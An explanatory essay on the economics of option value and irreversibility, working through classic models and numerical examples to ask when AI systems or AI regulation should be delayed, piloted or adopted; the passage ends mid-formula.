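# Keeping options open in AI policy when learning depends on research

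## Why waiting can be worth something

The option value of waiting is what a decision-maker gains by putting off a hard-to-reverse step until more information is available. Environmental economists developed the concept in the 1970s for land that a developer might build on, and financial economists later applied it to factories and other investments under the name "real options". Some people now use it to argue for delaying powerful AI systems, and others use it to argue for delaying the laws that would govern those systems.

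The argument for waiting assumes that new information will arrive in the meantime. That assumption needs checking in AI policy, because people can learn much of what they want to know about the dangers of advanced systems only by studying or using them, and some of that research makes the systems more capable. In the simplest case, though, the information arrives without any research or use, and the calculation is short.

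### A project that may get cheaper

*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives a simple example. A firm can build something that costs 3 today and will certainly pay 3.2. Next period the cost will change to either 2 or 4, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is zero, so money next period is worth as much as money now.

If the firm builds now, it makes 0.2. If it waits, it will build only if the cost falls, which gives it an even chance of making 1.2 or nothing. The expected value of waiting is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability, or 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.6. This is more than 0.2, so the firm should wait, even though the project would make money today.

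The extra 0.4 comes entirely from avoiding a loss of 0.8 half the time. The project is no cheaper on average next period, since the average of 2 and 4 is 3, which is today's cost. A firm that committed now to building next period whatever happened would expect 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, the same as it gets by building at once.

Waiting has this value only if the firm can't recover the money once it has spent it. A step is irreversible to the degree that it is impossible or very costly to undo. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a steel plant, which can make only steel, so its resale value falls just when its owner would want to sell it. If the builder would instead take the project back for a full refund, building now would beat waiting. The firm would keep its gain of 0.2 if the cost rose, and if the cost fell it would claim the refund and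 rebuild for a gain of 1.2. Its average gain would be 0.7.

The value of waiting in this example depends on the cost moving to 2 or 4 whether or not the firm has built anything. Pindyck has in mind the prices of labour and materials, and government regulations, which keep changing while the firm waits. If the cost instead stayed at 3 until the firm started building, a firm that waited a period would learn nothing, face the same choice as before and make the same 0.2, or a little less if there were any interest to pay. Pindyck also gives an example in which only building reveals the cost, and he finds no value in waiting there.

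### What the delay costs

Waiting usually has a cost, which the example leaves out by setting the interest rate to zero. Discounting includes this cost by counting money that arrives later for less than money in hand, which could be earning interest. At 10 percent a year, 110 next year counts as 100 today.

Pindyck's 1990 paper gives the example of a factory that costs 800 dollars to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 100 dollars this year, and from next year the price will be either 150 or 50 dollars permanently, with equal chance. Building now is worth 300 dollars after costs. Waiting a year, and building only if the price goes up, is worth 386 dollars, a gain of 86 dollars over building now.

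That 86 combines a loss from delay with a gain from information (figures are rounded). A firm that put the factory off for a year and then built it whatever the price would end up with 273, which is 27 less than if it had built at once, because losing this year's widget outweighs saving a year's interest on the 800. Looking at the price before deciding adds about 114. Economists call this gain from information the quasi-option value. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* makes the same split in general terms and disputes an earlier claim that the investment and environmental literatures had been measuring the same thing. The split is useful for policy because a delay that brings no new information still gives up the benefits of acting sooner.

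Building at once is sometimes better. If the factory cost less than 642 dollars, the firm should not wait, because the revenue it would lose during the year outweighs the chance of avoiding a mistake. The opportunity may also disappear within the year, because a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one firm or a mineral lease is running out. Waiting can still be better when this risk is large. In the example with costs of 2 or 4, it is better as long as the opportunity has more than a one-in-three chance of still being there next period.

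### Forests, a ring road and wild maize

The environmental version is older. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that uncertainty about the environmental costs of a damaging activity is, in certain important cases, a reason to restrict it somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners commonly replace an uncertain quantity with its average and treat that average as certain. Henry showed that planners who do this will take the irreversible step too often, even if they have no particular dislike of risk.

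Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the Arrow and Fisher model in a form that takes only a few symbols. Developing a piece of land brings a known benefit *B* in the present period. In the next period it brings either a gain *G*, with probability *p*, or a loss *L*, with probability 1 − *p*, and by then the planner will know which. Developing now is worth *B* + *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Waiting, and developing only if the news is good, is worth *pG*. Waiting is therefore better when

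(1 − *p*)*L* > *B*,

in other words when the expected loss that waiting avoids is larger than the benefit it gives up in the meantime.

The gain *G* has dropped out of the comparison because a planner who waits still collects it, if there is one. How much a project might eventually bring is therefore no reason to start this period rather than next. The only benefit that counts in favor of starting now is what the project would bring during the waiting period.

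Fisher and Hanemann wrote the paper to answer another economist, A. M. Freeman, who had disputed that quasi-option value is always positive. They traced the dispute to a confusion between the value of information and the net benefit of waiting. The value of information is never negative, because the planner is free to ignore it. The net benefit of waiting, after subtracting *B*, can easily be negative, and then the planner should develop at once, even though development is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher had never denied this. Fisher and Hanemann quote them as writing that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which one then balances against costs in the usual way.

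An option can be worth keeping even when the odds are against ever using it. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, illustrate this with a partly hypothetical case and largely invented numbers. A deliberate search of a remote mountain region in the Mexican state of Jalisco had turned up a perennial wild relative of maize, from which breeders might produce a cheaper crop. Fisher and Hanemann considered whether to develop the tract a year before that discovery. They gave preservation one chance in four of yielding anything, and put its expected future benefit at 0.76 billion dollars, against 3.1 billion for development. The option value was still 0.328 billion dollars, so development would be justified only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would build for any excess.

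Waiting has this value only under certain conditions. One is that the step is hard to undo, which is a matter of degree. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes effects that fade once nobody sustains them from effects that somebody could reverse by trying. A company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall the copies of a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) it has published.

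Waiting is also worthwhile only if new information can arrive. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, states that there is nothing to gain from delay if nothing can resolve our ignorance. Whoever waits must also be free to act on what they learn, by taking the step they kept open, which economists call exercising an option. A government gives up *B* and gets nothing in return if it postpones a decision and then can no longer take it, because a rival country has moved first or the firms concerned have become too powerful to oppose.

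### Delaying AI and delaying its laws

AI policy can delay AI itself or the laws on AI, and the inequality above applies to both. If a more capable AI system takes the place of the land development, *B* is what people would gain from the system during the delay and *L* is the lasting harm if it proves dangerous. For a large enough *L*, the system should wait. If a statute takes that place, *B* is the harm it would prevent during the delay and *L* is the lasting loss from a bad law, such as the products that nobody developed because of it. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) makes this second argument in comments to the White House science office. It would have the government apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety, gather evidence, and so keep the "option value" of waiting. Both uses of the argument are legitimate. But someone who knows only that a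 step is hard to undo and that its effects are uncertain has equally good reason to postpone the AI system or the law, and cannot choose between them on that ground alone.

The two delays also conflict. Unless developers hold back voluntarily, a government that delays its laws lets AI go ahead, and any lasting harm AI does in the meantime counts as a loss from delaying the law. *B* may then be very large. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied a similar problem in polluted lakes, where inaction is the irreversible step and regulating early keeps options open. If an authority controls pollution now and later learns that the lake was in no danger, it can let the pollution resume. If it does nothing, another species may replace the trout, which may never return even after the water is clean.

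Controls can also do permanent damage. The OECD chapter describes climate policy as irreversible on both sides, since money sunk into cutting emissions can't be recovered and warming can't be undone. AI policy seems to have the same problem. Deciding whether to wait requires evidence about how lasting each kind of damage would be in the particular case, and which uncertainties a delay would resolve.

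### Whether the news comes by itself

In the numerical examples, the information arrives at a set time. Exogenous learning is information that arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. The price of widgets is a pure case. Endogenous learning is information that arrives only if someone acts, by research, testing or use. The founding models assume that nobody has to develop the land to learn about it. In their 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann call this "a very important assumption".

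Fisher and Hanemann had already examined this in 1985, under slightly different names. They call learning "dependent" when development itself produces the information. For example, nobody knows whether the rock off the California coast holds oil in commercial quantities until someone drills exploratory wells. In such a case, the prospect of learning strengthens the argument for going ahead, at least part of the way. They call learning "independent" when the information comes from another source. They concede that this usually means paying for research, which isn't worthwhile if it costs more than the information is worth. But biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone clearing the land it grows on. As long as people can learn without developing, they argue, the case for postponing development stands. They also thought independent learning was more common, at least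 where the main uncertainty is about environmental harm.

Their distinction differs slightly from the one between exogenous and endogenous learning. They count research on preserved land as independent, but it is still endogenous, because a planner who preserves the land and hires no biologists may know no more next year than now. Similarly, policymakers who pause AI development may know no more at the end of the pause if nobody studies AI during it.

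Fisher and Hanemann's result also depends on research being able to continue while development waits. Botanists, for example, can study wild maize without clearing the hillside where it grows. In AI, research and development are only partly separable. Researchers can find some of a system's dangers in a laboratory, but others may appear only once a great many people use it. Some of the work that goes into understanding a system also helps its developers build a more capable one.

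## When information comes only from going ahead

The example of a cost that moves to 2 or 4 illustrates only half of Pindyck's argument. He studies large projects, such as building a power station or developing a new drug, whose total cost nobody knows until the work is over. He distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about that cost, which have opposite effects on the decision to begin.

Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material the job will take. Learning about it is endogenous, because the firm can resolve it only by doing the job. Input cost uncertainty, as in the earlier example, is about prices and regulations that change whether or not the firm is building, so learning about it is exogenous.

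Pindyck puts both into one equation for *K*, the amount the firm still expects to spend before the project is complete:

d*K* = −*I* d*t* + *b*√(*IK*) d*z* + *gK* d*w*

Here d*K* is the change in *K* over a very short time d*t*, and *I* is the rate at which the firm is spending. The term −*I* d*t* represents ordinary progress, in which each dollar the firm spends reduces the remaining cost by a dollar on average.

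The other two terms in the equation represent surprises. In them, d*z* and d*w* are random shocks, unrelated to each other, that average out to zero. The term *b*√(*IK*) d*z* represents what the firm discovers by doing the work, such as soft ground under the foundations. It contains *I*, so it is zero when the firm spends nothing, and a firm that stops work stops making these discoveries. It also shrinks as *K* falls, because a nearly complete job has few surprises left. The term *gK* d*w* represents changes in prices and rules. It does not contain *I*, so it keeps changing the expected cost during a delay. The constants *b* and *g* set the size of the shocks. If *g* is 0.2, changes in prices and rules typically move the expected cost by about 20 percent in a year.

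The best policy is to build as long as *K* is below a critical value. Technical uncertainty raises that value, because spending produces information as well as progress. Input cost uncertainty lowers it, because the cost may fall while the firm waits.

The contrast is greatest when the interest rate is zero, so the firm loses nothing by waiting. Suppose the completed project is worth 10. With no uncertainty, the firm should build if it expects to spend less than 10. With technical uncertainty alone, that threshold rises to 10 × (1 + *b*²/2), which is 12 if the standard deviation of the total cost is half the expected cost. With input cost uncertainty alone, the firm never builds, since it can always wait for a lower cost.

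A positive interest rate makes the results less extreme. In Pindyck's calculations with a rate of 5 percent, the critical value is 8.93 without uncertainty, because the payoff arrives only at the end. It rises to 10.69 when *b* is 0.6 and falls to 4.95 when *g* is 0.2. With both, it is 5.90.

The kind of uncertainty also depends on who is deciding. A small country considering whether to allow a new AI system may learn about its dangers by waiting, if other countries allow it earlier. The world as a whole can't learn this way, because someone has to allow the system first.

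### A first phase worth more than the whole project

Pindyck illustrates technical uncertainty with a project in two phases. The first phase costs 1 and has a 50% chance of completing the project. Otherwise the firm needs a second phase, which costs 4. The completed project pays 2.8.

The expected cost of completing the project is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so a firm that committed to finishing would lose 0.2 on average. But the firm can give up after a disappointing first phase, when finishing would cost another 4 and return only 2.8. The 1 it has already spent is gone either way. If the firm plans to stop in that case, starting the first phase is worth 0.5 × 2.8 − 1 = 0.4 on average.

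The difference of 0.6 comes from avoiding a loss of 1.2 half the time. The firm has to pay for the first phase to find out whether to stop, unlike in the example with costs of 2 or 4.

In practice there is often a middle option between building and doing nothing. Pindyck notes that a firm can sometimes pay for an engineering study and begin construction only if the study suggests that costs will be low. Like Fisher and Hanemann's biologists, the engineers would produce information without the irreversible step.

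This reasoning may also help explain why firms cut investment in buildings and equipment sharply in recessions, when uncertainty tends to rise, but cut research spending less. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, measured how closely each kind of spending followed the ups and downs of private output in the United States between 1950 and 2024. The correlation was 0.73 for equipment and structures and 0.45 for research and development, where 1 means that the two move exactly together. They used Pindyck's model to show how greater uncertainty could cause both patterns. A company can wait to see what happens to the price of steel, but it has to run a drug trial to learn whether the drug works. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it, since other economists have attributed the steadiness of research spending to the cost of adjusting research budgets.

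### Nuclear power plants in 1982

Pindyck applied the model to American electricity companies deciding whether to build nuclear plants at the end of 1982, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Construction costs had been rising sharply, and some companies were abandoning partly built plants. A kilowatt of nuclear capacity was worth about $2,000 at 1985 prices, and companies expected on average to spend $1,435 building it over about ten years.

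He estimated technical uncertainty from how much the expected cost differed between plants in the same year. The standard deviation was 46 percent of the expected cost, or 17 percent after allowing for differences such as region and the designer's experience. He estimated input cost uncertainty from how the average moved from year to year, which gave a range of 7 to 20 percent a year. Most of this movement came from continual, unpredictable changes in regulation.

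The table gives the highest expected cost, in dollars per kilowatt, at which Pindyck found that building was worthwhile.

| Technical uncertainty | No input cost uncertainty | Input costs vary by 7% a year | Input costs vary by 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,550 | 1,251 | 867 |
| 17% of expected cost | 1,609 | 1,260 | 871 |
| 46% of expected cost | 1,881 | 1,293 | 887 |

At 1,435 dollars, the average plant was worth building if input costs were stable, no matter how large the technical uncertainty was. But if input costs varied by even 7 percent a year, the company was better off delaying construction to see what regulators would require. Pindyck found that at 20 percent, companies should have stopped work on plants that were already 40 percent complete. That seems to justify some of the cancellations, such as that of the Marble Hill plant in Indiana, which was 35 percent complete.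 The 20 percent figure is less certain than the 7 percent one because it depends on his judgment that companies in 1982 could reasonably have expected costs to rise much more slowly than they recently had.

In the right-hand column, technical uncertainty raises the critical cost by only 20 dollars, compared with 331 dollars in the column without input cost uncertainty. Pindyck thought uncertainty about input costs would matter more for most large capital projects, but that technical uncertainty might matter more for some research. The developer of a new AI system faces both kinds. It doesn't know whether its methods will work, and chip prices and laws may change while it finds out. A government that leaves its future rules unsettled to keep its own options open may therefore give companies a reason to postpone investment.

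### When to keep paying for research

Most research has more than two phases, and its funder can reconsider many times. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out when a funder who can stop at any point should continue. In their model, the main uncertainty is about the benefit. Each stage costs money and reveals a little more about what the completed project will be worth, but nobody receives the benefit until every stage is complete.

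Let *C* be the expected remaining cost and *m* the benefit that the funder currently expects from the completed project, before subtracting that cost. The funder should continue as long as

*C* ≤ E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ *m*].

*Y* is a random number drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and the same standard deviation as the benefit. The right-hand side is the average of *Y* over the cases where *Y* is at least *m*. Roberts and Weitzman derived the rule by calculating the project's value for every combination of *C* and *m*, then finding the line where that value falls to zero.

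If the funder has almost nothing left to learn, the rule reduces to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which the expected benefit must cover the cost. With more uncertainty, the funder can accept a lower expected benefit. If the remaining cost is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the funder should continue when the expected benefit, *m*, is at least 0.79. The cutoff falls to 0.30 with a standard deviation of 1 and to about −1.04 with a standard deviation of 2. It becomes negative once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.25 times the remaining cost.

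A negative cutoff means it can be right to pay for research even if the completed project would, on average, do more harm than good. That average includes bad outcomes that the funder will avoid by stopping. At the cutoff of −1.04, the completed project still has about a 30 percent chance of doing more good than harm, and the early stages show whether that chance is rising.

However, the funder must be able to stop along the way. If it had to spend the full cost of 1 before learning anything, and could then only accept or reject the result, it would expect a benefit of about 0.38, much less than it had spent. Even when the funder can stop, a project that starts near a negative cutoff continues only if the results are better than expected, because the cutoff rises towards zero as the remaining cost falls.

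The formula assumes that the remaining uncertainty falls in proportion to the remaining cost, but Roberts and Weitzman also considered projects where it does not. In developing an aircraft, for example, wind-tunnel tests on small models may resolve a lot of the uncertainty for little money. When uncertainty falls faster than the remaining cost in this way, a large project can be worth starting even if its prospects are very weak. When it falls more slowly, the rule for a large project in its early stages is close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The case for beginning AI research to learn about a danger is therefore weaker if the danger becomes visible only near the end, in the most capable systems.

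Another assumption is that a small amount of information changes beliefs only slightly, which excludes sudden breakthroughs and setbacks. If a capability can appear abruptly between two reviews, the funder may pass the point where it should have stopped before it has a chance to stop.

Some research is optional because a project could go ahead without it. An oil company can run seismic tests before it drills, and a manufacturer can survey customers before it launches a product. Roberts and Weitzman found two cutoffs for these cases. The decision-maker goes ahead if the expected benefit rises above the upper cutoff, drops the project if it falls below the lower one, and pays for more research in between. If going ahead and dropping the project look equally good and some uncertainty remains, at least a little more research is worthwhile. A company faces this kind of choice when it decides whether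 to release a trained AI model and how long to test it beforehand.

### Synthetic fuel from coal

In 1980 the United States government was considering whether to subsidize plants that turn coal into liquid fuel. People were debating whether to launch a "crash program" to build an industry producing one or two million barrels a day by 1990. In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin argued that the government should instead ask whether the fuels looked promising enough to justify a further look. The case for public money was that a company building the first plants would pay to find out what the fuel really cost, while its competitors could use the knowledge too.

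Their main calculation assumed a $10 billion subsidy, enough for three to five full-sized plants using different processes. They estimated that building these plants would remove uncertainty with a standard deviation of $10 a barrel. If the fuel proved cheap enough, an industry producing a million barrels a day would follow after ten years.

With these figures and a 5 percent interest rate, a government that had to commit to the whole program in advance should begin only if it expected the fuel to be at least about $2.50 a barrel cheaper than oil, enough to recover the subsidy. A government that could stop at any time should begin even if it expected the fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more than oil. Weitzman and colleagues wrote that the "long shot" chance of a profitable fuel was the entire reason for proceeding.

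The fuel would cost an estimated 44 dollars a barrel, against 30 dollars for oil. This 14-dollar gap was 3 dollars too large to justify the program, but the decision depended on the gap in 1990. If half of the fuel's cost rose in line with the price of oil and the other half stayed the same, the program was worth starting as long as the price of oil rose by more than 3.2 percent a year above inflation. Weitzman and colleagues considered this plausible and recommended going ahead, but conceded that the program would not be worth starting if the price of oil was not going to rise. Their recommendation also depended heavily on the 10-dollar standard deviation, which they had to infer from scattered published remarks and conversations with energy specialists.

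The calculation also gives a rule for when to stop. The premium over oil that the government should tolerate shrinks in proportion to the money still to be spent, so it would fall from 11 dollars to 5.50 halfway through the program. A program that began with a gap of 11 dollars and still had that gap at the halfway point should close. Weitzman and colleagues argued more generally that the government should drop the fuels after a disaster, or if expectations merely stayed the same for some time.

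They repeated the calculation for a government that could stop only once, after spending the whole subsidy. The premium it could accept at the start was less than half as large in every case they tried. They suspected that three or four stopping points would be nearly as good as continuous review.

### Pilots while the technology improves

Firms often take a middle course between starting and waiting, experimenting on a small scale while the technology keeps improving elsewhere. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this choice for companies adopting AI. Tewari, who works at an investment firm that specializes in AI, describes the model's numbers as illustrative.

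The model has two periods. In each, a company that uses AI earns its capability multiplied by the quality of the AI it is using. Capability means things like usable data, trained staff and ways of checking the output. In the first period, the company can deploy AI fully, run a pilot, or wait. Full deployment costs 2 and starts earning immediately, but the installed system can benefit from only part of any later improvement in AI. A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing at first, but raises the company's capability from 0.8 to 1.2. Waiting costs nothing and leaves capability at 0.8. In the second period, a company that ran a pilot or waited sees how good AI has become, and deploys it only if doing so is profitable.

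Faster expected progress can then delay full deployment. Suppose today's AI has a quality of 1 and a deployed system can absorb 70 percent of later improvements. If the company expects quality to reach 1.4, immediate deployment is worth 0.016 under Tewari's formulas. Waiting is worth almost nothing and a pilot would lose 0.103, so the company should deploy. If it expects quality to reach 2.4, deployment is worth 0.681, but a pilot is worth 0.726. Better AI makes every choice more valuable, but a company that has already deployed misses 30 percent of the improvement, while one that ran a pilot can adopt the newer technology in full.

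More uncertainty about future quality, with the same average, also raises the value of pilots and of waiting, because a company that has not yet deployed can decide not to if progress disappoints. The value of deploying immediately stays the same, since in this model it depends only on the average.

A pilot is better than waiting only if it adds more to the expected profit from the later decision than it costs. Tewari argues that this depends on how much of what the company learns carries over to the next system. A polished demonstration built around one model's interface may leave the company with little it can use when a better model replaces that one. The company also needs to decide which results would lead it to deploy fully and which to abandon the project, or the pilot may become a permanent expense.

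The model combines exogenous learning, in which AI improves regardless of what the company does, with endogenous learning, in which the company gets better at using AI only by trying it. That is reasonable for a firm that buys AI from others, but less so for a leading developer or a government considering a general halt, because their decisions affect how fast AI improves. Tewari also treats the benefit of a pilot as certain, whereas a real pilot may show that AI is no use for the task.

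### Assumptions that may fail for AI

The arguments for taking a first step assume that the research does no harm beyond its cost, that stopping is free, and that the decision-maker will stop if the results are bad. Any of these assumptions may be false for research on powerful AI. We can use Pindyck's two-phase project, in which the first phase is worth 0.4, to work out how far each assumption can fail before the first phase is no longer worth paying for.

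If the first phase also does harm, for example by making dangerous systems easier to build, it is not worth running once the expected harm exceeds 0.4.

Stopping can be expensive if a company has signed contracts or customers depend on its system. In his result for nuclear plants, Pindyck assumes that stopping costs nothing and that work can resume later. In the two-phase project, the firm has a 50% chance of having to stop, so the first phase loses its value if stopping costs more than 0.8.

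A decision-maker may also continue after bad news, because of competition or a reluctance to write off what it has spent. Continuing after a bad result loses 1.2, so the first phase is worthwhile only if the chance of stopping is greater than one in three. But Pindyck cites a model by the economist Jeffrey MacKie-Mason in which investors and managers abandon too many projects because their interests and information differ.

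Smaller failures can also combine. An expected harm of 0.2 and a stopping cost of 0.4 would together cancel the value of the first phase, even for a decision-maker who was certain to stop.

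## Testing AI first or learning from its use

Two economic models of AI adoption lead to opposite advice, mainly because they assume people find out that a technology is harmful in different ways. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that the danger becomes apparent with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and conclude that society should adopt it gradually. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes that people discover harms only by using the technology, which is generally a reason to adopt it sooner. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call these learning by waiting and learning by doing, and include both in one model.

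Both models work out what a "social planner" should do. This is an imaginary decision-maker who weighs the benefits and harms to everyone.

### When time reveals the danger

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In a disaster, the sectors using the new technology suffer continuing damage, and some of them can't switch back.

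Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a constant rate *λ* (lambda) per year. The longer society goes without one, the less likely it is that one is coming at all. The odds are the probability of a disaster divided by the probability that there will never be one, and they fall as follows:

odds after *t* years = odds at the start × exp(−*λt*)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the probability starts at 20 percent, so the odds are 0.25. They set *λ* at 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the odds are exp(−1), or about 0.37, times their starting value, and the probability is 8.4 percent. After 40 years it is 3.3 percent.

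The number of sectors using the technology does not appear in this formula, so learning is exogenous. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity but also thought it reasonable, because people can recognize many misuses of a technology before it is widespread.

The planner then compares what a sector gains by switching now with what it might lose. In the illustration, a sector should switch when

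*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the extra output from switching. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, and *μλ* is roughly the chance that it arrives in the next year. If it does, the sector has a chance *η* of being unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman set *η* at one half.

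The square brackets contain the loss to a sector that is stuck. The sector loses the old technology's output and suffers damage of *D* times the new technology's output, minus the new output it gains. These losses continue forever and grow every year. Dividing them by the interest rate *ρ* minus the relevant growth rate, *g*ₒ or *g*ₙ, converts them into a single sum today.

If every sector could switch back, *η* would be zero and a sector should switch as soon as the new technology was more productive. Because some sectors can't, the planner starts with those where a disaster would do the least damage. In the illustration, *D* ranges from 1 to 5. As *μ* falls, the planner can accept more damage, so more sectors switch. Once *μ* is small, halving it roughly doubles the amount by which damage can acceptably exceed output. Adoption therefore starts slowly and accelerates.

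The table shows the path this rule produces with a 4 percent interest rate and an old technology that grows 2 percent a year.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors switched if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Sectors switched if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
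| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, because its advantage over the old technology builds up sooner. But it takes longer to reach every sector, partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities. A system that writes better, for example, also writes better disinformation. At 4 percent interest, a loss that begins at one dollar a year is worth 71 dollars today if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 dollars if it grows by 3.8 percent. With faster growth, a short delay also gives up less of the technology's value, because more of that value lies in the distant future.

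This result depends on growth being close to the interest rate. If the interest rate is 5 percent and nothing else changes, the faster technology reaches every sector first under the same rule, after about 32 years compared with 36 for the slower one. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that the effect reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the new technology's output. Faster growth is therefore a reason for caution only where a disaster's damage would exceed that output, and even then it may not delay full adoption.

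Companies have adopted AI much faster than this. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that 35.3 percent of American firms with at least 250 employees were using AI in some part of their business in late March 2026. Using AI for one task is much less than switching a whole sector to it, but in the illustration nobody should have started by then. Acemoglu and Lensman expect firms to move too fast because firms bear only part of the damage they cause, but even the self-interested firms in their illustration wait about nine years. Real firms evidently expect to suffer much less harm than those firms do, which doesn't prove that society will also suffer less.

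### When only use reveals it

Gans uses a simpler model with two periods. In each period the planner chooses a level of adoption between 0 and 1. Full adoption brings a benefit *b*, and if AI is harmful it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Partial adoption scales both down. The planner initially thinks AI is harmful with probability *μ*, and discounts the second period by a factor *δ*, which is less than 1.

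If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out by the end of the first period equals the level of adoption, *x*. Full adoption always reveals the harm, half adoption reveals it half the time, and no adoption never does. If no harm has appeared, the probability that AI is harmful falls to

*μ*(1 − *x*) / [*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*].

For example, if *μ* starts at 0.4 and adoption is at half, *μ* falls to 0.25. If nobody uses AI, *μ* stays at 0.4 however long the planner waits.

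Gans represents the alternative by replacing *x* in this formula with a fixed number, the chance that a laboratory detects the harm if it exists. He attributes this "lab learning" to Acemoglu and Lensman, although in their model the information arrives without anyone running a laboratory.

He then compares first-period adoption under each kind of learning with adoption by a planner who can't learn. The result depends on whether the planner can undo adoption, and on whether the planner is an optimist, who would adopt AI even without learning more because *b* is greater than *μd*, or a pessimist, who would not.

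| | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | More reason to adopt early | Optimists adopt less, pessimists may adopt more |
| Laboratory learning | No change | Optimists adopt less or the same, pessimists do not change |

When the planner can undo adoption, early use of AI is valuable both for what it produces and for helping the planner decide whether to continue. Laboratory research provides the same information however many people use AI in the meantime, so it gives the planner no reason to change first-period adoption.

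When the planner can't undo adoption, optimists who adopt AI at full scale may soon regret it. Pessimists wouldn't adopt it at all without the prospect of learning, but if use is the only way to learn, some of them should start on a limited scale in the hope of good news.

### One example in all four cases

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, the discount factor is 0.9 and the probability of harm is 0.4. A period of full adoption is then worth 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2 on average. This planner is a pessimist and would never adopt AI without more information.

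If the planner can undo adoption, trying AI is worthwhile. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period but reveals whether AI is harmful. If it isn't, which has a 60 percent chance, the second period brings a benefit of 1. If it is, the planner withdraws it and gets nothing in the second period. The plan is worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.34. The first period is like the first phase of Pindyck's project, where the firm pays to find out whether to stop.

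Now suppose the planner keeps AI out of use for the first period while a laboratory tests it for harm. If AI is harmful, the laboratory has a 50 percent chance of detecting it. The laboratory has an 80 percent chance of finding nothing. In that case, the probability of harm falls to 0.25, and adopting AI in the second period is worth 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.18, a little over half as much as learning from use.

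Waiting would be worth more than immediate adoption if the laboratory detected existing harm more than about 72% of the time. With a perfect laboratory, waiting would be worth 0.54, because the planner would get the same information as from full adoption without the first-period loss of 0.2. A laboratory that detects existing harm less than a quarter of the time is worth nothing in this example, because AI would be too risky to adopt even if the laboratory found no harm.

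If the planner can't undo adoption, full adoption is worth −0.38, the same loss of 0.2 in both periods after discounting. A smaller start doesn't help enough. If the planner adopts AI at level *x* and expands to full adoption when no harm appears, the plan is worth

−0.18 + 0.52*x* − 0.72*x*².

The last term is the loss from being unable to undo the start. It contains the square of *x* because a larger start is more likely to reveal harm and worse to be left with. Even the best start, *x* = 0.36, loses 0.09, so the planner should not start at all. Waiting for the laboratory is still worth 0.18, because a planner who has waited has nothing to undo.

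At a slightly lower probability of harm, 0.35, a partial start is worthwhile. The best level is about 0.46, and the plan is worth 0.09. Waiting for the laboratory is worth 0.27, three times as much, and is the better choice at any detection rate above about 0.21.

The next table gives the value of the best plan in each case, including a case for an optimist. When harm exists, laboratory testing detects it half the time.

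| Probability of harm | Use, can be undone | Use, cannot be undone | Laboratory, can be undone | Laboratory, cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.40 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the top row, a planner who couldn't learn would adopt AI fully and expect 0.19. If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning from use lowers the best starting level from 1 to 0.59, and the prospect of a laboratory report lowers it to zero.

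All these values come from Gans's payoff functions. Some of the cutoffs printed in his January 2024 draft do not follow from those functions. When the planner can undo adoption, full adoption pays if

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*),

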